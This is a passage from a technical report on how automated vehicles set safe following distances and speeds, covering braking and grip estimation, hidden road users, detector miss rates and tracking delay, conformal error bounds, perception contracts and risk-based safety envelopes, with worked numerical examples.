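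The two methods differ more when cars move sideways. RSS treats two cars as safe if either the gap along the road or the gap across it is large enough. Nistér and colleagues point out that when a car edges diagonally into a slow, congested lane, neither gap may be large enough, although people do this every day. The Safety Force Field considers both directions together, so it can allow this manoeuvre, as well as a swerve that reduces the overlap more than braking would.

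The Safety Force Field, however, leaves reaction time out of its rule, so each developer has to make the system send the braking command early enough for the brakes to act on time. For the two oncoming cars, a reaction time of 0.5 s raises the required distance from 37.5 to 52.5 m. Anyone judging a system based on the Safety Force Field should therefore ask where its developer added the delay.

### Braking capability changes on the road

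In the worked RSS case, the required gap doubled when the rear car's braking capability fell from 6 to 4 m/s². If the rear car's software still used 6 m/s² and kept a gap of 42 m, and the front car braked at its limit, the rear car would hit the front car at about 18 m/s. Using a braking figure from a dry test track, or from the legal braking test the car passed when new, can't prevent this.

A downhill slope reduces braking capability because gravity pulls the car forward. A gradient of one in ten reduces it by about 1 m/s², leaving the example car 5 m/s² on a dry road and 2 m/s² on a wet one. Its safe speed on the wet road falls from 20 to about 17 m/s. Bends also reduce braking capability, because the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car. At 20 m/s on a curve with a radius of 200 m, turning uses 2 m/s². If the wet road allows 3 m/s² in total, about 2.2 m/s² remains for braking,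 since the two forces act at right angles.

A heavier load usually lengthens the stop. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Real Time Dynamic Brake Assessment* reports that, at the same brake pressure, the same truck stopped sooner with a light load than with a heavy one in most cases, except on steep uphill grades. Heat also weakens the brakes. According to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, a truck brake normally runs at about 260°C, and poor linings may lose up to a third of their effectiveness above about 315°C. A loss of a third would reduce deceleration from 6 m/s² to 4 m/s², as in the worked case.

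A vehicle can estimate much of this without braking hard. A map or an accelerometer gives the slope, the response to engine power indicates the load, and the energy of recent stops indicates how hot the brakes are. *Onboard Model-based Prediction of Tram Braking Distance* (2020) describes a program that simulates a tram's stop in real time from its speed, its weight, the slope and the grip of the rails. Systems that monitor the brakes themselves are less developed. TRL's *Brake Performance Monitoring Systems* reports that current systems for measuring braking performance in service are available only for trailers. Koopman and colleagues suggest that an automated car could test its brakes by using them occasionally.

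### What a car can know about grip before it brakes hard

Grip is the hardest part to measure. A braking tyre turns slightly slower than the road passes beneath it, and this difference is called slip. At small slip, braking force grows roughly in proportion to slip on any surface, and sensor noise tends to hide the differences between surfaces. These differences become clear only near the peak force, when the tyre is about to lose grip. In *Bayesian Optimization-based Tire Parameter and Uncertainty Estimation for Real-World Data* (2025), a tyre model fitted to simulated data with slip of up to 2% greatly overestimated the peak force. The data had to extend to about 8% slip to include the peak.

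*Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (Ojala, 2026) compares several estimators of the friction coefficient on a simulated car that crossed patches of different grip. The coefficient is the fraction of the car's weight that its tyres can turn into horizontal force, so 0.1 corresponds to about 1 m/s² of braking. Estimators that updated continuously were wrong by 0.26 to 0.29 on average, which is almost the difference between the example car's dry and wet roads. Those that ignored moments of low slip were wrong by 0.10 to 0.14. Ojala made the simulated car accelerate, brake and steer sharply to make the grip measurable, and expects larger errors in normal driving.

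Even an error of 0.1 matters on a wet road. If the example car's true braking capability were 2 m/s² instead of 3, its safe speed at night would fall from about 16 to 13 m/s. Gentle driving still gives a lower bound on braking capability. If a car has just slowed at 2 m/s² without sliding, that stretch of road allows at least that much deceleration, and a cautious builder would assume no more without other evidence.

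These estimates all describe the road already under the wheels. A camera can classify the surface ahead, but only roughly. Svensson and Törngren (2021), in *Fusion of Heterogeneous Friction Estimates for Traction Adaptive Motion Planning and Control*, found that neither source alone was good enough for a car that adapts its manoeuvres to the grip, but that combining them gave nearly optimal behaviour in their first simulations. Data from other vehicles can also help. *Learning to cooperatively estimate road surface friction* (2023) describes a commercial service from NIRA Dynamics that collects data from cars while they accelerate or brake and sends it to a central server. Ojala's own method, which works on recorded drives, reduced the average error to 0.05. Its estimates come too late for the recording car but could warn those behind it.

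If the rear car underestimates its own grip, it only drives more cautiously, but *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) points out that underestimating the front car's grip is dangerous, because the front car will stop sooner than expected. Using one grip estimate for both cars may therefore be unsafe, even on the same road. Koopman and colleagues describe a front car braking on cleared wheel tracks while the car behind, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice.

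### Choosing the limit for the conditions

Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap required when both cars travel at 25 m/s and the rear car takes 0.5 s to react. It ranged from 1.4 m, when the rear car had excellent brakes and the front car braked poorly, to 727 m, when the rear car was on ice and the front car was on a surface with very good grip. A single gap for all conditions would therefore be as impractical as a single speed limit.

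One proposal is to divide the operating domain into small regions, such as flat dry motorway or icy hills, and calculate the worst case for each. The proof then holds within a region, and the uncertainty is whether the car has chosen the right one. The car can also switch regions early, for instance to the one for ice before it reaches a bridge in near-freezing weather.

*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea in a driving simulator. Every two seconds, a vision-language model (a network that interprets images and answers in words) classified the road as dry, wet or snowy from the front camera and judged the visibility. A table converted the road label into a friction coefficient, and a controller running 20 times a second kept the car within limits based on RSS. In 54 runs behind a car that suddenly braked to a stop, the car with adaptive limits succeeded every time.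 With the limits fixed at values for a dry road and good visibility, it succeeded in 44 runs, including only 9 of the 18 on snow.

In most of the failures on snow, the car steered and braked harder than the snow allowed and slid out of its lane, rather than causing a rear-end collision. The fixed gap was long enough in these scenarios. A builder who adjusted only the following distance would miss the danger of sliding.

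The perfect score may not carry over to real roads. The friction value for each label matched the simulator's own, so a correct label gave the car the correct value. On a real road, "wet" covers a wide range of friction, and a camera may not distinguish water from a thin layer of ice. The snow was a texture laid over the road, and the model had been trained on images from the same simulator.

### Road users hidden from view

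A clear view of the road ahead doesn't show who may enter it from the side. Suppose the example car passes a row of parked vehicles, and a child runs out from between them at 2.7 m/s. If the car leaves 3 m between its side and the parked vehicles, the child needs 1.1 s to reach its path. The front of the car can avoid the child if the car either stops short or gets past first, and one of these is always possible when its stopping distance is no longer than the distance it covers in that time. With T for the child's 1.1 s, this gives

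v ≤ 2b·(T − t)

or about 7.3 m/s (26 km/h) on a dry road. With only 2 m at the side, the limit drops to 2.9 m/s. A car that braked whenever it saw a child would sometimes stop in the child's path when it could have passed, so it has to choose correctly. The child could also still run into its side.

RSS is less strict here. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let a car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not dash into its path, because they think driving would be impossible if the car had to assume the worst about every hidden space. At a blind junction, for example, a distant car could always be approaching too fast for it to pull out safely. They therefore let the car assume a maximum speed for hidden traffic and approach slowly enough to be safe against anything within that limit. Nistér and colleagues place imaginary road users where one could reasonably expect them, behind parked cars and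 at blind corners, and also limit their speed.

Koopman and colleagues would vary the assumption with the evidence. They rate the chance of a child running out as low in the middle of the night and higher when children are nearby. If a ball rolls into the street, the car should slow to a very low speed. On the street in Santa Monica where the Waymo car struck a child, the evidence would have included other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles.

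The car in front can hide an obstacle too. Suppose the example car follows at 30 m/s with the 42 m gap from the worked case, and the front car swerves around a stopped vehicle when 10 m from it. The example car then has 52 m to stop but needs 90 m, and it hits the vehicle at about 21 m/s unless it can also swerve. RSS permits this gap because it lets the car assume that the driver in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be false. Applying the stationary-obstacle limit as well would reduce the danger by holding the car to 28 m/s by day, but only a gap close to the full stopping distance would remove it.

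### Worst cases and reasonable assumptions

The common objection to strict limits is that they would bring traffic to a halt. In the worked case, a rear car that assumed no limit on how hard the front car could brake would have to allow for an instant stop and stay 98 m behind. With cars 5 m long, a lane would then carry about 1,050 cars an hour, compared with 2,300 at a gap of 42 m. Other drivers would also move into the longer gaps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept the objection and argue that regulators should set reasonable values for the assumptions.

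The standards body IEEE addressed part of this task in standard 2846, published in 2022. The standard sets out the minimum assumptions about other road users' "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour that a safety model must consider in a range of scenarios. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* slides (2022) contrast this with assuming that anyone might jump sideways into the road at any moment. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* adds guidelines for choosing values to suit the scenario and the road. IEEE's working group has also completed an amendment, 2846a-2025.

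This is a fair answer for people's behaviour, because a society can decide what drivers may expect of one another and hold them responsible when they don't meet those expectations. It still leaves some risk, as IEEE acknowledges in a companion white paper. If the front car in the worked case braked at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the car behind would hit it at about 12 m/s despite following the rule. Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles aren't designed to brake above about 10 m/s², but that better tyres or brakes can raise the figure.

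The answer works less well for physical conditions. An agreement among road users doesn't change the grip on an icy bridge, and the standard's assumptions concern how other people behave, not the car's own braking. A builder therefore has to support a value for b_min with measurements, although they can defend one for b_max by citing a standard.

Most of the evidence on how well such rules work comes from simulation. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) used RSS to decide when a car could safely let a remote computer plan its trajectory (its exact motion over the next few seconds). The simulated drives became safer, though the car could use the remote computer less. But safety was measured using RSS itself, which favours a system built to follow it. *Vision Zero* (2019), by the developers of RSS, estimates that a driver-assistance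 version would prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes, but bases the figure on the capabilities of existing sensors, not on crash records. Yang and colleagues cite studies that fitted RSS's parameters to recordings of human driving. Values that match average drivers may be too lax in bad weather and needlessly cautious in good weather.

All of these calculations also depend on accurately measuring the gap to the right vehicle. Overestimating the gap reduces the margin by the same amount, and a missed detection removes the constraint. As *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out, RSS can't guarantee a safe distance from a vehicle that the car hasn't detected.

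## Measuring how uncertain the detector is

A builder has to measure separately how often the detector misses a vehicle and how accurately it locates the ones it finds, because missed vehicles and position errors affect the safety calculation differently.

### Errors that a margin can and can't cover

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) sorts perception errors into four kinds. A detector can miss a real object, report one that isn't there, put an object in the wrong class, or mismeasure a property such as the object's position or speed.

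Measurement errors can be expressed as extra distance the car must keep. If the detector places a stopped car at 63 m when it is 60 m away, a safety margin of 3 m makes up the difference. An error in speed must first be converted into a difference in stopping distance. In the earlier case of two cars travelling at 30 m/s, a front car that is really doing 28 m/s would stop in about 7 m less than the software expects, so the gap has to be about 7 m longer.

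A wrong class matters when the software assumes different behaviour for different classes. If the detector labels a cyclist as a signpost, the software will plan as if the cyclist will not move. If the detector tends to confuse two classes, builders can limit the harm by applying the more cautious assumption to both.

When the detector misses an obstacle, the software has no distance from which to subtract a margin. If the example car misses a stopped car 40 m ahead in daylight, its software still treats 80 m as clear. Only a margin of at least 40 m would cover that miss, and a margin large enough to cover a miss at any distance would prevent the car from moving at all. The builder instead has to measure how often the detector misses obstacles and give it enough chances to detect one before the car must start braking.

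False detections are easier to notice than missed objects. *Failing to Learn* (2017) points out that test drivers can flag false detections because the car stops or swerves for objects that aren't there, whereas little work had gone into finding missed objects automatically. Detectors at that time had far more misses than false detections. A builder who relies on drivers' reports will therefore undercount misses, and needs recordings in which people have marked every real object.

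### The number a constraint needs

Developers usually summarise a detector's performance by its average precision. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Average precision combines the two over many thresholds and every frame of a test set.

The constraint requires the probability that the car has detected a relevant object by the distance at which braking must start. At 20 m/s on a dry road, the example car takes 33 m to brake and covers another 5 m while the braking force builds up, so the braking command must come 38 m before the obstacle. On a wet road, it must come 72 m before. A detector that finds every stopped car within 50 m but only half of those further away would work well on the dry road but badly on the wet one, even though its average precision would be the same on both.

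Average precision also ignores when detections occur. Mao, Yang and Dally (2019), in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, note that a detector that finds an object only in the second half of its appearance scores the same as one that finds it in every other frame. When they deleted the first five detections of every object, average precision fell only from 0.64 to 0.63, but the average delay before detection rose from 9.0 to 13.8 frames. A method that combined information from several frames raised average precision from 0.64 to 0.68 but also increased the delay. The detectors they tested are old, but average precision still ignores timing. Distant cars appear small, and in the same tests objects less than 40 pixels across took about twice as many frames to detect as those over 100 pixels.

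An average over lighting conditions can be just as misleading. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) tested a system in which a camera confirms obstacles that radar has found. Its overall precision was 0.66, but precision was about 0.77 by day and only 0.27 in the evening, when street lights and reflective surfaces caused false confirmations. Recall was at least 0.99 in all conditions. The evening recall is uncertain, however, because a precision of 0.27 means that at most 24 of the 92 evening samples contained a real obstacle. A system that found all 24 could still have a true miss rate of over 10%.

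Darkness can even make some objects easier to detect. *A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (2026) reports almost perfect detection of flashing blue lights up to 40 to 50 m away at night, when they stand out against the background. The example car's detector loses 30 m of range for stopped cars at night, so its builder can't apply the same darkness correction to every type of object.

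The builder therefore needs a table of detection probabilities for each combination of range, light level and object type. To claim a 99% detection rate with 95% confidence, a team needs 299 encounters without a miss for each entry. Ten range bands, two light levels and five object types make 100 combinations, which require about 30,000 encounters. Thirty frames of the same parked lorry count as one encounter, because whatever hides the lorry in one frame probably hides it in the next.

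### How misses become delay

The example car's reaction time of 0.5 s allows five frames for five detections, so it is correct only if the detector finds the obstacle in all five. If the tracking software requires five detections in a row, a single miss resets the count to zero.

Let p be the chance of detection in each frame, and suppose for now that the frames are independent. To reach five in a row, the tracker must first reach four and then wait one more frame. With probability 1 − p that frame is a miss, and the tracker starts again. If E₄ and E₅ are the average numbers of frames needed for four and five in a row, then E₅ = E₄ + 1 + (1 − p)·E₅. Applying the same step from one detection up to five gives

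E₅ = (p⁻⁵ − 1) / (1 − p)

| Chance of detection per frame | Average wait | Wait that one obstacle in 100 exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5 frames (0.17 s) | none |
| 0.9 | 7 frames (0.23 s) | about 19 frames (0.6 s) |
| 0.8 | 10 frames (0.34 s) | about 35 frames (1.2 s) |
| 0.7 | 16.5 frames (0.55 s) | about 63 frames (2.1 s) |

At 30 m/s, the car covers one metre per frame. With a detector that finds the obstacle in 70% of frames, the car loses 11.5 m on average compared with a perfect detector, and almost 60 m in the worst of a hundred cases. In practice, the detection rate p rises as the car gets closer, so a builder should replay recorded approaches rather than rely on one value of p.

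A more lenient tracker could act after any five detections, consecutive or not. The average wait would then be 5/p frames, or only about 7 at p = 0.7, but a flickering false detection would also reach five more easily.

Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, measured this trade-off on a robot that moved among pedestrians. They gave seven trackers the same lidar detections and counted a track as established when its next full second of output was correct and unbroken. After 0.2 s, one tracker had established 45% of its tracks and a more selective one 29%, but the selective tracker's output was slightly more precise. Half a second after the first detection, the trackers had established only 39 to 56% of their tracks. Crowds are harder to track than a lone stopped car, so these percentages don't apply to the example car. But they suggest that a builder should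 measure the confirmation delay instead of inferring it from the tracker's settings.

### Misses that come in runs

The formula assumes that the detector's errors are independent from frame to frame, which is seldom true. If low sun or an unusual shape makes the network fail in one frame, it will probably fail in the next one too, because the two frames are almost identical.

Mao and colleagues found this pattern in their video tests. If one detector's misses had been independent from frame to frame, 0.4% of objects would have remained undetected after 100 frames. The actual figure was 3.6%, nine times as many. Most of the objects they examined that took longest to detect were blurred, very small or largely hidden.

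The effect is greatest for the long runs of misses that cause crashes. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped car. The moving car's tracker drops the stopped car after nine misses in a row, and five more lead to a crash. At 30 frames a second, those 14 frames last less than half a second. If the detection rate is 90% and frames are independent, the probability of missing any given 14 frames in a row is one in a hundred trillion. If the average rate is still 90% but each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability of missing all 14 rises to about one in 40.

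The flashing lights of emergency vehicles can cause such a run. *PaniCar* (2025) reports that one detector's confidence in a car with these lights was highest at about 10 m. Confidence fell at shorter distances because the lights saturated the image, and at longer ones because they hid the car. An autonomous car's own movement can also interrupt tracking. *A2RL Vmax* (2026), a collection of recordings from autonomous racing, reports that rapid changes in the car's heading break up its tracks of other cars, so a swerve might make the car lose the obstacle it is avoiding.

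Assuming that misses are independent can also make a tracker discard a real object. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe a distant black car that a lidar detector lost for three frames. Before the misses, the tracker gave the car a 99.9% probability of existing. With a detection rate of 95% and independent misses, three misses would cut this to 11%. If the tracker allowed for the possibility that the car was temporarily undetectable, the probability would still be 87.5%.

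Their correction barely changed the overall tracking score, which rose from 73.4 to 74.7 with a simple detector and from 86.4 to 86.6 with a stronger one. These gains modestly support the method, though a score averaged over thousands of ordinary frames would hardly reflect the few runs of misses that matter. The builder of a safety calculation should record how long runs of misses last in each condition and never multiply single-frame miss rates together.

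Trackers can follow an object through a short run of missed detections by predicting its movement. In tests by Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados, the best of seven trackers still located the pedestrian correctly after one second without detections in 45% of cases, while five of the others did so in fewer than 1%. A stopped car's position is easier to predict.

### What a confidence score means

A detector gives each detection a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software discards detections that score below a threshold. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the detector is right, so that nine in ten detections with a score of 0.9 are real. To check this, developers run the detector on data it wasn't trained on, group the detections by score, and compare each group's average score with the share that are real. If the detector is overconfident, they can fit a correction that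 rescales its scores.

Calibration holds on average over the data used to check it. In the emergency-braking tests, a confidence of 0.66 would have matched the overall fraction of confirmations that were correct, but it would have been too low by day and far too high in the evening. A missed object usually has no score, so a detector can miss many objects even if its detections are perfectly calibrated.

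The cause of the uncertainty also matters. Sensor noise varies randomly from frame to frame, so averaging over several frames reduces it. If each distance measurement is typically wrong by 1 m and the errors are independent, the average of five is typically wrong by about 0.45 m. Averaging may not help with unfamiliar input, because the network has learned nothing that applies to it. A lorry lying on its side may produce the same wrong answer in every frame, sometimes with high confidence, and only new training data will correct the error.

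*Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (Walia, Black et al., 2025) argues that the errors of learned vision systems depend largely on their training data, and that changes in lighting or a blocked sensor can produce inputs unlike that data. A calibration check on familiar data can't detect when this happens, so the car also needs a monitor for unfamiliar input.

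### A bound with a stated coverage

To set a margin, the builder needs an error bound in metres and a probability that the error stays within it. Split conformal prediction provides both without assuming anything about the network or the distribution of its errors. It is called "split" because the builder holds out some data from training and uses it only to calculate the bound.

Suppose the builder holds out recordings of 199 approaches to stopped cars. For each one, they note how far the detector overestimated the distance at the point where braking had to start, since an underestimate only makes the car more cautious. They rank the 199 errors from smallest to largest and choose an acceptable failure rate α, here 5%. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, give the rank of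 the error to use as the bound:

k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With N = 199, k is 190. If the 190th error is 3.2 m, the probability that the detector will overestimate the distance by at most 3.2 m on the next approach is at least 95%, because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking and is within the bound in 190 of them.

Higher coverage needs more data. With only 199 errors, a 99.9% bound would have to use the 200th-smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the bound becomes infinite. The builder would need at least 999 approaches to get a finite bound.

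A missed detection should count as an infinite error. If the detector never reports a car, that approach has no distance error to rank, but leaving it out would make the bound cover only the cars that the detector finds. With ten misses among the 199 approaches, the 190th smallest error is infinite, so no finite margin achieves 95% coverage.

The calculation assumes that the held-out approaches and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change the probabilities. Approaches recorded in summer aren't exchangeable with one in the first snow of winter.

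A system's own behaviour can also break the assumption. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) simulated a small wheeled robot that stood in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. A network estimated the robot's position and heading from each camera image, choosing among 15 combinations. The conformal method turned its answer into a set of possible combinations, and the robot could take only actions that were safe for all of them. The team calibrated the method on images from random positions, but once the robot was moving, its own actions determined which images came next. They propose recalibrating on new data collected with the restricted robot, but leave a proof that this works to future research.

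When Scarbro and colleagues raised coverage from 95% to 99.5% in the same experiment, the robot less often left the taxiway or turned too far. But the sets grew, and the robot more often reached a point where no action was safe for every combination.

### One scene and one whole drive

A coverage of 95% is an average over all the situations in the data. If four in five approaches took place by day, the bound could hold in almost 99% of daytime approaches but only 80% of those at night, and overall coverage would still be 95%. The method therefore gives no guarantee for a particular foggy junction. The builder can calculate separate bounds for day and night, but each needs its own set of approaches.

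The 95% is also an average over the different sets of approaches the builder could have recorded. With a set of 199, the bound's true coverage will usually be between 92% and 98%.

A bound for one moment also does not cover a whole drive. If a bound holds with 95% probability at each of 90 steps, and the errors are independent, it holds at all 90 with a probability of only about 1%. One remedy is to divide the 5% failure rate by 90 and calculate a stricter bound for each step. This is valid even when the errors are correlated, but it requires at least 1,799 recorded drives and tends to give bounds too wide to be useful. A simpler remedy is to take the largest error from each recorded drive and rank those instead. The bound then covers 95% of whole drives of the same length and kind, but every moment gets a margin based on the worst moments of the recorded drives.

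### Bounds that vary with the state

Detectors are usually more accurate in some situations than in others, so a single error bound that covers them all is too wide for most. Walia and colleagues use a model in which part of the measurement error grows in proportion to the quantity measured. For example, a 5% error in distance would be 4 m at 80 m but 1 m at 20 m. A car that applied the 4 m bound everywhere would leave 3 m more than it needed when following at 20 m in slow traffic.

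Geng and colleagues use recorded runs to find where the error is large. They divide the possible states into regions, take the largest error from each run within each region, and apply conformal prediction to those errors to bound the error in each region. They split the total failure rate among the regions so that all the bounds hold together over a whole run with 95% probability. A search program chooses the region boundaries and each region's share of the failure rate to keep the bounds tight.

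They first tested this on a simulated car that has to gain momentum to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images. Of 4,000 runs, they used 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to calculate the bounds and 2,000 as a test. They used the bounds to calculate the range of positions the car could reach at each step. With seven regions, the total width of these ranges was 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best version of an older method whose bounds varied with time. The bounds held in 95.2% of test runs. With only two regions, the width was 9.8, much worse than the older method, so the division has to be fairly fine.

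The gain was smaller in the second test, a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that used lidar to take a corner. Most of its error occurred near the corner. Using nine regions reduced the total area the car could reach only from 2.47 to 2.46 m², although the guaranteed distance from the wall increased from 20 to 21 cm. The calculation took over 200 hours, about as long as with the older method. That is acceptable before release but too slow for a car to repeat on the road.

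*VISION-SLS* (2026) uses a similar bound to plan movements that pass through places where perception is accurate. In tests on a model racing car's lidar data, it kept the car safe in 100% of cases, compared with 93% for an earlier method. Its guarantee holds only if the error stays within the bound.

### Perception contracts

A bound that varies with the state is harder to use on the road than in simulation. Geng and colleagues knew the true state of each simulated car, so they could look up the bound for the right region. A car on the road has only its detector's estimate, and if that estimate is badly wrong, the car may use the bound for the wrong region.

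Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, address detector uncertainty with a perception contract, which assigns to each true state a set of outputs that the detector may give. The contract must meet two conditions. The first, conformance, is that the detector's real output must fall within the set in every environment the contract covers. The second, correctness, is that the vehicle must stay safe whichever output in the set its controller receives. Engineers can then test the detector against the first condition and analyse the controller against the second.

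Miao and colleagues reverse a contract to use it while driving. They find the true states that could have produced the detector's output and pass the most dangerous one to the controller. If a reported distance of 30 m could come from any true distance between 24 and 33 m, the controller acts as if the true distance were 24 m.

They learned these sets from about 5,000 examples, collected in three hours of simulated driving in varied weather, and tested them on a cruise-control system that also kept the car in its lane. The 54 test scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but in only nine with the real detectors, all in clear weather. Correction made 33 of the other 45 scenarios safe and lengthened the journeys by an average of 2.8%.

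In the remaining 12 scenarios, the true state had fallen outside the set, so the contract no longer described the detector. On data held out from training, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, but the safety proof requires it to do so every time. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that any method that learns the sets from data will have the same problem.

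## Adding detection error to the safety distance

The simplest way to use an error bound is to assume the detector is always wrong by the full amount, in the more dangerous direction. The car then acts as if the obstacle were as close, and approaching as fast, as the bound allows.

### The worst error within the bound

Suppose the example car is travelling at 30 m/s on a dry road. Its detector may overestimate the distance to an obstacle by up to 5 m, and underestimate the closing speed (the speed at which the gap shrinks) by up to 0.5 m/s. Call these bounds ε_d and ε_v. Replacing v with v + ε_v in the stopping-distance formula shows how much distance the speed error adds, and the range error comes on top:

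m = ε_d + ε_v·(t + v/b) + ε_v²/(2b)

The first term is the 5 m by which the obstacle may be closer than reported. In the second, t + v/b is the time the car takes to stop, here 5.5 s, so an error of 0.5 m/s adds 2.75 m. The third is the distance needed to brake from 0.5 m/s to rest, about 2 cm. The margin is therefore about 7.8 m, and the car needs 98 m of clear road instead of 90.

| Speed | Margin on a dry road | Margin on a wet road |
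|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.1 m | 7.0 m |
| 20 m/s | 6.9 m | 8.6 m |
| 30 m/s | 7.8 m | 10.3 m |

The margin grows with speed because a faster car takes longer to stop, which gives the speed error more time to build up. A wet road has the same effect. The range error often grows too, since a faster car has to measure the distance to obstacles further away. If the bound on range error were 5% of the distance, it would be about 2 m for a stop from 20 m/s and almost 5 m for one from 30 m/s.

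The margin can also be expressed as a lower speed. If the detector may report a stopped car at 80 m when it is at 75 m, the highest safe speed on a dry road by day falls from 28.1 to 27.1 m/s. Allowing for the speed error as well lowers the limit to 26.6 m/s.

The two bounds can fail separately, so a builder who wants 95% probability for the whole margin should start with 97.5% for each.

### The same sum around an industrial robot

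Factory engineers use a similar sum to let a robot arm work near people without a fence. The method, speed and separation monitoring, makes the robot slow down or stop before anyone comes too close. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula for the protective separation distance from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

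- S_h is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped.
- S_r is how far the robot moves during its reaction time.
- S_s is how far it moves while stopping.
- C allows for a person reaching into the monitored area before the sensor responds.
- Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person is walking at 1.6 m/s towards an arm that is moving towards them at 1 m/s. The system reacts in 0.2 s and the arm stops in another 0.3 s. The person covers 0.8 m in that time and the arm 0.35 m. With 0.2 m for reach and 0.1 m for the uncertainty in the person's position, the arm must begin its stop when they are 1.45 m apart.

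Uncertainty in the robot's own position adds almost nothing to the safety distance. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* puts it at about 0.1 mm. Uncertainty in the person's position depends on the scanner's resolution and on how well the software aligns the scans. No term in the safety distance accounts for a person the sensor fails to detect.

Delays need the same care as position errors. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that the standards for safety-related control systems require these terms to include worst-case computing times and the effects of hardware faults. Its framework omits S_s because it is meant to keep the robot from having to stop. Omitting S_s here would shorten the safety distance by 15 cm, but the arm would not have room to stop if it had to.

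ISO (2025) has since moved most of the specification into ISO 10218-2, its main standard for industrial robot installations. The annex on the separation distance is normative, so an installation that uses the method must follow the annex to comply. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the European Union listed the standard as harmonised on September 7, 2026. Manufacturers who follow it can therefore presume that they meet the safety requirements it covers in the EU's Machinery Directive. The standard excludes service robots that the public can approach and doesn't cover the hazards of a mobile platform's driving, so a carmaker can use the formula but can't rely on the legal presumption.

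### Accepting a stated risk

Adding up worst cases can be more cautious than the builder intended. Suppose the 5 m and 2.75 m in the example car's margin are each exceeded one time in a hundred, and the two errors are independent and normally distributed. The combined error would then exceed 5.7 m one time in a hundred, and 7.8 m less than one time in a thousand. If one fault causes both errors, however, the margin needed for a one-in-a-hundred risk is closer to 7.8 m than to 5.7 m. For example, a detector that misjudges a lorry's size may get both its distance and its closing speed wrong.

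*Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) lets the builder set a risk threshold directly. A safety envelope is the set of states from which the car can still avoid a collision. For a following car, it is a minimum gap. The "true" envelope is the one the car would calculate if it could observe everything perfectly. The car must apply an envelope large enough that the probability of the true one being larger stays within the threshold. The method finds this envelope by working through worst cases iteratively.

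The earlier case of two cars travelling at 30 m/s, where the rear car needed a gap of 42 m, shows how such a search can work. Suppose the detector reports the front car's speed as 30 m/s, but the true speed may be lower. If it is lower, the front car will stop sooner.

| Front car's true speed | Probability | Gap needed | Chance that an even longer gap is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 m/s | 0.1% | 56 m | 0% |
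| 27 m/s | 0.9% | 53 m | 0.1% |
| 28 m/s | 6% | 49 m | 1% |
| 29 m/s | 24% | 46 m | 7% |
| 30 m/s or more | 69% | 42 m | 31% |

The search starts with the worst case, 56 m, and moves down the table as long as the chance in the last column stays within the threshold. With a 1% threshold, it stops at 49 m. A 0.1% threshold would require 53 m.

Bernhard and colleagues applied their method to the RSS rules and compared it with several other safety designs in a simulated motorway merge. They could adjust the balance between safety and performance by changing the risk level, but the result also depended on the amount of perception uncertainty. This supports using the method to set how cautious a controller is, but a builder can't learn from the simulation which risk level is acceptable or whether a real detector's probabilities are correct.

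The threshold is not the probability of a crash, because a gap that is too short leads to a collision only if the front car brakes hard while the gap is still too short.

*Motion Planning for Connected Automated Vehicles at Occluded Intersections With Infrastructure Sensors* (2021) applies a similar limit to a car's planned path. It adds the probability that the perception system is unreliable directly to the plan's risk, so if perception is reliable 99.9% of the time, no choice of path or gap can bring the calculated risk below 0.1%.

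### RSS with a set of possible worlds

*PURSS* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020), short for "perceptual uncertainty aware RSS", has the perception system pass on a set of possible descriptions of the surroundings instead of just one. The set contains the true description with a chosen probability β, and the car may take only actions that are safe under RSS in every description in the set.

In the worked example, the front car has a measured speed of 30 m/s with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. The speed range is 29 to 31 m/s when β is 68%, and 28 to 32 m/s when β is 95%. Using the lower end of the range raises the required gap from 42 m to 46 m at 68% and to 49 m at 95%.

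A 95% range centred on the estimate excludes 5% of cases, but half of these are harmless because the front car is going faster than 32 m/s and needs less room behind it. Limiting only the dangerous errors to 5%, as Bernhard and colleagues' definition does, would allow a gap of about 48 m instead of 49 m.

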